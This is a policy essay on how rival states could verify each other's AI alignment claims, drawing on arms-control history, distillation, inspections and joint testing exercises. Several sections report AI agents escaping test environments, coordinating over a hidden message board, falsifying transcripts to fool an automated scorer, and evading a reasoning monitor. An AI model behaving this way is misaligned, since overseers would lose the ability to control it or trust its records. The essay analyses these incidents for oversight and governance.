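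Even then, the United States could not take Yeltsin's word as proof. Leitenberg quotes US officials saying in 1994 that his decrees "have not filtered down to the working levels". Western visitors had still not seen the military sites in May 1996.

A costly signal can fail if the receiver has other reasons to disbelieve it. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and the United States destroyed its stocks, which seems about as strong a signal as a state can send. But the United States had also run a disinformation campaign falsely implying that it had a secret programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, summarizes research suggesting that the campaign may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme never ended.

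Pasechnik could expose the Soviet claim because people inside the programme knew it was false, but a defector from B could not expose an honest mistake this way.

### Iraq before 2003

Iraq had the opposite problem. Its claim to have disarmed was largely true, but other governments did not believe it. According to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center notice for a seminar by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons of mass destruction in the summer of 1991 and disbanded the programmes soon afterwards. Saddam Hussein ordered full cooperation with inspectors in August 1995, but his officials kept acting as if they had something to hide. Destroying the weapons in secret also made the disarmament much harder to prove. B could make a similar mistake by deleting early, unsafe versions of its model and the records of how it fixed them.

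According to a post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, Saddam obstructed inspectors after a decade in which the United States had answered Iraqi violations with only occasional air strikes. He may therefore have expected a small penalty, but in 2003 the United States invaded and ended his government. Deterrence depends on the penalty the claiming state expects, which may differ greatly from the actual one.

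Historians disagree about whether better evidence would have helped. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides the scholarship into two schools. The security school holds that the US government invaded mainly because it feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, so convincing proof of disarmament might have prevented the war. The hegemony school holds that the aim was to preserve and extend American dominance, which would have given the United States a motive to reject even a true claim of disarmament.

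Iraq's options were bad whichever school is right. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that revealing more about past weapons made sanctions relief unlikely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. The leadership also had trouble controlling its own officials, which made the dilemma worse.

In the formula with false alarms, this means setting a = 1, so that honesty is always punished. If the other values stay at G = 10, L = 30 and F = 20, the required chance of detection rises from 25% to 75%. A state that discovers a mistake in its own alignment claim could face the same problem if the penalty for admitting it is as large as the penalty for being caught. The agreement could avoid this by setting a much smaller penalty for errors that B reports itself, such as returning to the pause but keeping its deposit.

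## What the evidence gives away about a state's capabilities

Iraq also had reason to obstruct inspectors for Saddam Hussein's safety, whether or not it was hiding weapons. The inspectors wanted access to his palaces, which were big enough to conceal weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him, and anything the inspectors learned about his guards and routines could reach those opponents.

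*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats Iraq as one case of the transparency-security trade-off, which it argues is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their arms. An honest B might refuse to prove its alignment claim for the same reason.

### A floor and a ceiling on openness

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A wants to prevent state B from arming in secret. B can stay closed, which leaves A to rely on spies and satellites, or it can let A's monitors in. For an agreement with monitors to work, B must be open enough that A would probably catch it cheating, because otherwise B will cheat. But B must not be so open that A would gain more from exploiting what it sees, by attacking or building up its own arms, than from keeping the agreement. If catching cheating requires more openness than this limit allows, the two states cannot make a deal.

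In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether B was complying, the states could always reach an agreement, however tempted B was to cheat. B could let A see more and more until cheating was hopeless, and both would save the cost of an arms race. Mistrust alone therefore can't explain why agreements fail. In Coe and Vaynman's account, B resists opening up because A would also see things unrelated to compliance.

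A heavier penalty for false claims can make up for less access, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose A has a 10% chance of catching a false claim with a published summary, 40% with a supervised test and 80% with full access to the weights. A could gain 1, 4 or 20 by exploiting what it learned at each level, and keeping the agreement is worth 5 to A. With the heavy penalty in the earlier calculation, A needed a 25% chance of detection, so the supervised test is enough and A has no reason to abuse it. With the light penalty, A needed 67%, which only full access provides, and A would then rather exploit the weights than keep the agreement.

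According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off between verification and secrecy is worst when the restricted thing is small, quick to make and similar to permitted things, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. Verifying alignment involves all of these problems. Inspectors need extensive access because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, even an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. But a state can safely allow only limited access, because the weights that would show whether a model is safe also contain all its capabilities.

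Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed them, and Britain objected because it feared inspectors would see how few supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard".

Coe and Vaynman's three sets of cases account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but that does not show that the trade-off decided most of these cases. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader, can make agreements possible.

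### The 1963 test ban

The talks on banning nuclear tests are the clearest example of states giving up part of an agreement to avoid inspections. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War concluded in Geneva that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But the posts' readings were not always enough to distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

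The governments then argued for years about how many visits to allow. In the early 1960s the Americans usually asked for 20 a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The usual Soviet figure was three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article that applies the lessons of arms control to AI, writes that Washington was asking for seven by early 1963. Daley regards both sides' numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept.

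The Soviet government believed that the inspectors would be spies. It had some grounds, because American officials saw inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society to "qualified observers", in President Eisenhower's words. Coe and Vaynman cite a secret 1963 paper, prepared for the US arms-control agency, that identified the loss of information about targets as the main Soviet worry. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also had a bluff to protect, because he had greatly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons his country could deliver, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. If Moscow had let the inspectors in, he wrote in his memoirs, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

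According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev agreed in July 1963 to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, saying this was feasible because it avoided the issue of inspections. The negotiators finished the treaty in 12 days. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but underground testing became routine, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept developing new weapons.

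Besides inspections, there were two other obstacles: the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to continue testing anyway, and conservative senators would accept only an ironclad system. A and B would also be tempted to avoid inspections, which they could do by replacing the alignment milestone with a fixed date. Finke rates a fixed date as easy to check but a poor guide to the real risk.

### What A could learn from B's results

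A good score on an alignment test can reveal how capable B's model is. A model might pass only because it is too weak to misbehave, so B has to show that its model could have done the harm. To get credit for B-7 not breaking into forbidden computers, for example, B must first show that B-7 can break into them. A then learns something about B's ability to attack computer networks, which is probably among B's best-kept secrets.

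Revealing failures is dangerous for a different reason. A transcript of B-7 acting against its instructions shows which circumstances led it to do so, and A may be able to recreate them. If B's ministries and power companies use the model, A could then sabotage them from within. A also has a motive to keep quiet about any failure it finds, as intelligence agencies sometimes do with software flaws, even though B can't fix a failure it doesn't know about.

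The tester also reveals information about itself. If A asks forty questions about one pathogen or one type of industrial controller, B can guess what A fears and perhaps where A is vulnerable.

B's safety methods may be worth stealing because they could also make A's models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, came partly out of safety research and helped turn raw language models into useful assistants. A method that keeps an agent within its instructions for a whole day would also make the agent more useful. Some kinds of safety research reveal less than others, but a full account of how B passed could help A build stronger models.

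These leaks add up over time. Daley warns that a series of reports, each harmless by itself, could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring. The rival can also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. B therefore has to consider what A might learn from them in five years as well as what A can learn today.

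### Copying a model by asking it questions

Keeping the weights secret does not fully protect a model. A can still copy some of its abilities by sending it many questions, saving the answers, and training its own model to give similar ones. Developers call this distillation and routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models without permission. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies add that the Chinese government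 probably knew. China called the accusation "groundless", according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

Some details of the accusation are imprecise. The agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. This does not refute the general charge, which several American companies had already made.

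Two of those companies published figures that help show whether an alignment test could be used to hide copying. According to the law and national security website Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese labs and its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described an attack on its Gemini model that used 100,000 queries.

A test in which the model answers 3,000 separate questions takes only about 0.02% of Anthropic's figure. Testing an agent takes many more exchanges, because the model has to see the result of each step before it chooses the next. The table assumes 200 steps per run, an invented figure, and uses the rule of three to calculate how many clean trials B needs.

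| Failure rate B claims to be below | Clean trials needed | Exchanges, one question per trial | Exchanges, 200 steps per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 6 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 60 million |

Even the smallest agent test would produce six times as many exchanges as the attack on Gemini, and the largest would produce nearly four times as many as Anthropic counted. B has to give A more material for copying if it wants to prove a stronger safety claim.

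The number of exchanges probably overstates the danger, because alignment tests keep returning to a few kinds of temptation, whereas a copier would pick questions that bring out the skills it wants. But an agent does a lot of ordinary skilled work, such as writing code, before it reaches the point where it might misbehave. The transcripts are even more valuable to a copier if they include the model's written reasoning, which the US agencies say Chinese firms tried to extract.

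A copy may also lack the original's safeguards. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, warned that distillation can strip out the guardrails that keep answers neutral and truthful. If safety training can be lost in the same way, A could use an alignment test to build a model with B-7's skills but without its safeguards.

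The standard defence against copying would ruin the test. The US agencies advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, and to watch for new accounts that immediately use the model as heavily as they can. A's testers would use B's model in the same way. If B altered its answers to them, A would be measuring a different model from the one B uses, so the agreement has to forbid such alterations and protect the answers from copying some other way.

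### Releasing less, and what it costs

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States needed to know whether a Soviet factory that made permitted missiles was also shipping banned ones. Coe and Vaynman describe the negotiators' solution, a sensor at the factory exit that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

B can limit what A learns by reporting only whether its model passed each test. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Since k pass-or-fail results can come out in 2ᵏ ways, A learns at most log₂(2ᵏ) = k bits from them, however cleverly it chose the tests. It usually learns less. If A was already 95% sure that the model would pass a test, the result gives it about 0.29 bits on average. An exact count of failures in 3,000 trials has 3,001 possible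 values and can reveal up to 11.6 bits, while the full transcripts could contain many millions of bits.

A few bits can still reveal a lot. Suppose A wants to know the longest job that B-7 can finish by itself and has narrowed it down to 128 possible lengths. If A can set each new test at the middle of the remaining range, it needs only seven results to find the answer, because 2⁷ = 128. The states can prevent this by fixing the list of tests in advance, but sometimes one bit is enough to give away a secret. Khrushchev, for example, was hiding whether Soviet forces were as strong as he claimed, which a single yes or no would have revealed.

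The limit also covers only the reported results. A may learn more from how long the test took or how much electricity the data centre used while it ran.

If A sees only a pass or fail, it cannot tell a comfortable pass from a narrow one, or notice that a fault in the test let the model through. For example, the misconfigured router in AISI's simulated network let models skip part of the test, and a "pass" would not reveal this. B could instead report its failure rate in bands, such as below 0.1%, from 0.1% to 1%, or above 1%. This tells A a little more, but repeated tests of slightly different versions could reveal where B stands within a band.

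A state could also delay publishing the details. If Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, as Finke assumes, detailed American scores published six months late would reveal little about the current frontier. But A has to make its decision before it sees the details, and if they show that B should not have passed, B may already have been training for half a year.

For documents, B could set up a reading room where A's experts study test plans and safety reports but cannot take away copies or notes. Companies do something similar when they show confidential files to a possible buyer. The experts will still remember the best ideas, and they cannot rerun an analysis at home. B can also see which pages they spend the most time on.

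A state could send its rival redacted safety reports, but the rival won't know whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a failed test. The two states could let a third party read the full reports and confirm that each redaction is of a kind they agreed to allow.

That third party could also act as a neutral monitor, which Coe and Vaynman suggest could see everything and report only whether the state was complying. This would in principle remove the trade-off, but both states would have to trust the monitor. A might fear that it would cover up for B, while B might fear that A's spies would infiltrate it. The CIA reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq and used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. A monitor that holds the secrets of several states would be an even more attractive target for spies. Harack and colleagues propose giving part of this role to a data centre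 that both sides have checked, so that fewer people would see the secrets.

Daley proposes a standard for all such arrangements, called filterability, under which B should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on their promise to ignore everything else. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley cautions that this does not show the approach would work against a hostile state.

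He also describes how protecting secrets can backfire. State B withholds data for fear of spying, which leaves state A less certain. Opponents of the agreement in A's government use the uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which makes B more afraid of spying. Better analysis by AI could speed up this cycle, because it helps A work out B's secrets as well as detect violations.

### Who learns more from talking

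Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that some former US officials responsible for China openly describe safety talks as a source of intelligence. One of them, Jeannette Chu, was the senior export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. At an event in July 2026 she said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

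This argument is good for persuading sceptics in Washington, but officials in Beijing can read it too. Although Chu no longer speaks for the US government and China has agreed to the talks, her remarks give Chinese officials a reason to send people who know and say little, much as Eisenhower's interest in "qualified observers" gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse inspectors. Lim and Kok note that Beijing already objects to safety measures that could restrict its ability to catch up.

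Detailed evidence from the state that is behind would probably show how far behind it is, while evidence from the leader might show its rival how to catch up. The CIA found a similar imbalance in 1951, when it studied what inspections would reveal. It expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" in atomic research and the United States to learn more about general conditions in a closed country.

A state can also ask for access because it expects a refusal. Coe and Vaynman's appendix describes how the United States proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would reject them and look bad. In the missile talks of the early 1980s, US negotiators asked for inspections "anytime anywhere", but American policymakers eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal. A and B could discourage such demands with a rule that each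 must allow the same access to its own models that it requests to the other's.

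## Choosing between inspecting safety processes and testing models

If each state has to grant the other whatever access it requests for itself, A will probably start by requesting access it would be willing to give B. Letting a rival see how the developers work is easier to accept than letting it run the model. By inspecting their work, A can check B's claims about its safety process, such as that the developers ran the tests they described, who approved the results and what they did when something went wrong.

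### What inspectors would look at

| What A inspects | How B could fake it | What could expose the fake |
|---|---|---|
| Test records | Leave out bad runs, or invent results for runs that never happened | Gaps in run numbers; computer and electricity logs that don't match |
| Sign-off rules (who may approve or stop a run) | Backdate approvals, or appoint a committee that never refuses | Runs that began before their approval; a year without refusals |
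| Incident logs | Omit an incident, or record it as a routine fault | Reports from victims; a harmless planted incident that never reaches the log |
| Security of the weights | Show a well-guarded copy and keep another elsewhere | Network records of large transfers; attempted break-ins by A's experts |
| Staff interviews | Coach the staff, or offer only loyal ones | Separate interviews with people whose names A picks from the records |
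| Protected whistleblowing | Punish informants quietly, or plant false ones | A channel outside B's control; checks of each tip against the records |
| Resident evaluators | Move sensitive work to another site | Chips whose working time the site's records don't explain |

A convincing fake has to agree with everything else A can see, and B controls only its own reports. For example, 3,000 runs like AISI's network tests, at 15.4 hours each, would take about 46,000 hours, which should show up in the data centre's logs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons, similarly compares what a state reports with what inspectors collect and with outside material, such as news reports and information from other states (Krawec, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, 2026).

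Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for many kinds of claim, including those about models and development practices. But when the states are rivals, an engineer in B who tells A's inspectors about a failed test may be committing espionage under B's law. The agreement would have to make such reports legal, and an engineer with family in B might still keep quiet. MIRI's *Summary* of the same work suggests prearranged interviews. If A drew the names at random, nobody would have to attract attention by volunteering, though B would still suspect A of using the interviews to recruit spies.

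B's records may also contain fakes that B doesn't know about, because a model can falsify its own transcripts. This happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents tried to convince an automated scorer that they had solved their tasks honestly. The agents worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such alterations, all of them small tests of the technique.

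If 7% of transcripts are altered, a random sample of 30 has about an 89% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would still have to notice the alteration, and the investigators' automated search missed some. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the 7% figure unless the two refer to different logs.

### The case for each

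Process records usually reveal less than test results, since a rival state would learn little about what a model can do from the date on which a committee approved a test. Processes also outlast models. Anthropic has disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models in 2026, each involving a different model. A rival state would have needed a new behavioural test for each model, while a single inspection of the company's testing procedure could have covered all four. Governments also have inspectors who already audit safety procedures at nuclear plants and airlines, but far fewer people who can judge a test of alignment.

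Testing models has less of an advantage in secrecy when inspectors need to know why a model misbehaved. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. OpenAI let them publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of that reasoning, to protect its intellectual property.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They cannot rule out that it misled them. A's inspectors would face the same difficulty with B's records. They could use B's model, which would mean relying on the system they are judging, or bring their own model, which would mean letting it read B's secrets.

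The main argument for testing the model is that B can follow its process faithfully and still produce an unsafe model. Anthropic audited its models before release and says it later found more severe misalignment than the audits had revealed. A could have inspected the audit file for Claude Mythos 5, found every document genuine, and still drawn the wrong conclusion about the model.

### Three warnings at OpenAI

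The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI's technical report describes how the trouble began two months earlier.

By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet through Artifactory, an internal service for downloading software, and were using it to leave messages for one another. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the agents' message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

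A process inspector who could read the incident log would have had grounds to object after each of these events. Staff had noticed warning signs, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. A rule requiring a senior person to read all earlier alerts before approving a restart might have prevented the attack.

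An inspector who asked which runs the company monitored could also have found a weakness before anything went wrong. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning, but mainly on internal coding work rather than research runs like these. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, because the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the planned fixes.

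Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, but these warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight. A large laboratory produces many alerts, and an inspector reading them in May might have worried about different ones. An inspector who visited in April and checked only the written rules would have read about an isolated test environment with controlled internet access, and probably approved it.

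Testing the model could have caught the problem only if OpenAI had tested the right model in the right setting. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a requirement to test models before release would not have covered it. OpenAI wrote a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym only after the incident. The company found that the attack rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. If A had tested the customer version, it would have gotten reassuring results about a setup that the research agents weren't using.

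The tasks also influenced the agents' behavior. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Testing one agent on an impossible task might have revealed that it would look for a way to cheat, but could not have shown what about 1,200 agents would do once they found one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

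OpenAI and the outside investigators also disagree about why the agents broke in. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Breaking into a company to learn how to deceive an examiner is a worse sign for alignment than copying answers, and A would not have learned of this possibility from OpenAI's account alone.

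OpenAI agreed to limited terms for the investigation described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. The investigators spent six days on site, spoke in depth with nine researchers and could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. The agreed questions excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the investigators examined the models' behavior but not the company's process. They say they knew a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes.

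### An empty log at Anthropic

An inspector reading Anthropic's incident log would have found no record that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, because nobody had noticed. Anthropic discovered the break-ins when it searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), all three happened during exercises run with an outside testing firm, Irregular. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

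Process inspectors could have found the cause by following the work to the contractor and asking when anyone had last checked the connection. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence and had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of the evaluation transcripts. An inspector could have discovered both facts from documents and interviews. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that the task can be solved.

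Sometimes a safeguard works but doesn't cover everything it should. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractor chats ran without the filters for eleven months, until April 2026. Testing the model would not have revealed this gap, because the filters are separate from the model. An inspector could have found it by comparing a list of the company's systems with a list of where the filters ran.

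Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers to Congress suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth break-in, from January, which the company found in August while assembling transcripts for an outside inspection by METR.

Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the problem because none combined a task that was impossible to solve within its limits with mixed signs about whether the environment was real. When Anthropic later built such a test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. A behavioural test could therefore have found the problem, but only if someone had thought of the scenario.

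In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. An inspector who accepted the first explanation would have told the company to seal its test environment. That would have been good advice, but it would not have changed the models' behaviour.

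The new monitors have a related weakness. When Anthropic tried one type on the old transcripts, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

### What outsiders can inspect today

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give independent "embedded evaluators" the same access as employees to models still in development. The evaluators would check whether a model had crossed agreed danger thresholds. The news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to this unilaterally and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match it. US regulation does not require the companies to keep these promises.

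Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests what such access might involve. METR gets an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for employees to share confidential information. That is much more than OpenAI allowed, but METR is still investigating past incidents rather than maintaining a continuing presence during training.

China has binding rules that apply when a company offers generative AI to the public. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that some companies must complete a security assessment and a filing before launch, and that regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 goes further. It lists models that deceive evaluators or escape test environments among the risks, and recommends that developers validate safety during training. But it is only guidance, and it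 gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right to stay in a laboratory.

Chinese regulators therefore have legal powers that American evaluators lack, but Amodei's proposal would let outsiders see more of a model's development. The Chinese rules would apparently not cover a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because its developer used it only for internal research. Embedded evaluators could examine such a model if the company told them it existed.

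Neither arrangement gives a rival state any access. A could ask to read B's filings or the reports of B's evaluators, but it would be relying on people chosen by B's government or companies. Amodei also combines his proposal with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such a plan by its effects on competition as well as on safety.

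### The nuclear operators' peer reviews

Nuclear plant operators have inspected one another's safety processes across a political divide before. They learned from the 1986 Chernobyl accident that one badly run plant anywhere could damage the whole industry. In May 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). In its peer reviews, experienced staff from other plants visit a power station, watch people work, read records, interview employees and compare what they find with good practice elsewhere. The operator gets a confidential report.

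A and B could likewise use working engineers as reviewers. An engineer who has run safety tests is more likely than a diplomat to notice that an approval took five minutes or that nobody on the night shift knows how to stop a run.

The analogy fails in several ways. A power company in one country loses little if a plant in another country becomes safer, but under the individual rule A may lose its lead if B fixes its safety problems. Nuclear engineers also broadly agree on what a well-run reactor looks like and can compare decades of operating records, but nobody has a record of aligned frontier models to compare B's process with. Even with that experience, the reviews did not prevent the Fukushima accident in 2011. WANO then extended them to matters such as emergency preparedness.

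WANO's reviews also have a different purpose, which is to help an operator improve. Confidentiality makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes. A needs a verdict on whether B may resume training, and B's engineers will be less candid if an admission could prolong the pause. The states could hold confidential peer reviews among engineers that have no effect on the milestone, separately from formal inspections that do. B would have to trust A's engineers not to report to A's inspectors, which would be hard for a rival.

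### Matching the method to the claim

If B claims to have done something, such as reporting every run of a test, A should inspect the process, because the model's behaviour cannot show whether B did it. If B claims that a safeguard is in place, A's inspectors should find out which systems it covers and then plant a harmless violation to see whether the safeguard responds. If B claims that a model misbehaves at a certain rate, A needs to test that model and inspect enough of the process to confirm that B reported all the runs and did not train the model on the test questions.

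An alignment milestone will usually be a claim about behaviour, so A should not accept it on process evidence alone, however good the records are. But a serious process failure should be enough to reject it. If B hid some of its runs or ignored an incident like the one on 27 June, A can no longer rely on the test results. The states should list such failures among the objections they agree on in advance, or A could use a missing signature to keep B paused.

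## Who runs the tests, and whether allied joint testing can include rivals

Once A decides it must see B's model tested, the two states must agree on who tests it. Friendly governments have practised testing AI models together since 2024, but even they have struggled to get the same result from the same model.

Allied governments have run joint tests through a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies like Britain's AISI. Originally the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States helped lead the first of its three joint exercises but does not appear among the participants in the second or third, and China took part in none of them.

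### Three exercises among partners

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had released publicly. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the three public tests they used, one of which consisted of school maths problems. On the maths test, Singapore at first measured 89.9% correct answers, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, although the American and Singaporean teams had given the model the same eight worked examples.

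The teams shared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to how much text each team let the model write and how each team's software picked out the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. If an agreement had set a pass mark of 95% (an invented figure), the model would at first have passed in the United States and failed in Singapore. The British score, with a margin of 0.6 percentage points either way, would have been too close to the pass mark to show whether the model had passed.

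On a reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote different instructions to see how much the wording mattered. The American team, which worked harder on its instructions and had the model reason step by step, scored 82.7 out of 100. The British team scored 73.3 with basic instructions. In an alignment test of B's model, B would have a reason to write instructions that bring out the model's best behaviour, and A would have a reason to write ones that bring out its worst.

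Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, according to Singapore AISI's February 2025 summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the institutes tested whether two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, handled harmful requests safely in ten languages. On average, human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, especially when the request included a trick to get around their safeguards.

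A third model also judged the answers. Its verdicts differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Often the tested model gave a warning and then the harmful information, and the AI judge passed the answer because of the warning. One question asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The tested model explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI judge found this answer acceptable, but the human reviewer did not.

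The reviewers also had to decide whose law applied. Canada's institute, which handled the Cantonese part, found that one request meant to test for copyright violation was harmless in Canada because the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired there. A and B would probably disagree about more serious matters, such as whether a model should obey a security ministry that asks it to monitor someone.

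The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), came out the following January. In Singapore's part, an agent could pass by refusing a malicious request, ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or finishing an ambiguous job without leaking anything.

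The higher-scoring agent passed about 57% of the tasks in its best language and averaged about 46% across languages. The other passed about 35% in its best language and averaged about 23%. An agent also failed a task if it refused a harmless job or could not work the tools, so these figures reflect more than safety. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless jobs. Each language had only 156 tasks, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

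This time two AI judges marked the agents' work. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, they disagreed with the human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time on average, and 36% and 41% of the time in their worst languages. Both were stricter than the human reviewers in Mandarin, but they were usually too lenient. For example, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In another case, a judge noted that an agent had started on the task it was supposed to refuse, but still recorded an outright refusal.

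Such a judge could not support the claim that B-7 attacks other computers in fewer than 0.1% of runs. In a test of 3,000 runs, that limit allows fewer than three attacks, but if people disagreed with 23% of the judge's verdicts, they would dispute about 690. Judges have probably improved since mid-2025, and an attack is easier to recognise than a careless disclosure. Even so, A would want people to read a large sample of the runs the judge passed.

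In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office varied the settings. One model solved fewer tasks when they increased the randomness of its output, while the other's results hardly changed. Faults in the test computers affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. A tester could therefore deliberately make a model look weak by choosing an unsuitable setting or leaving a fault in place, and later call it a mistake.

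### The same test in Singapore and Korea

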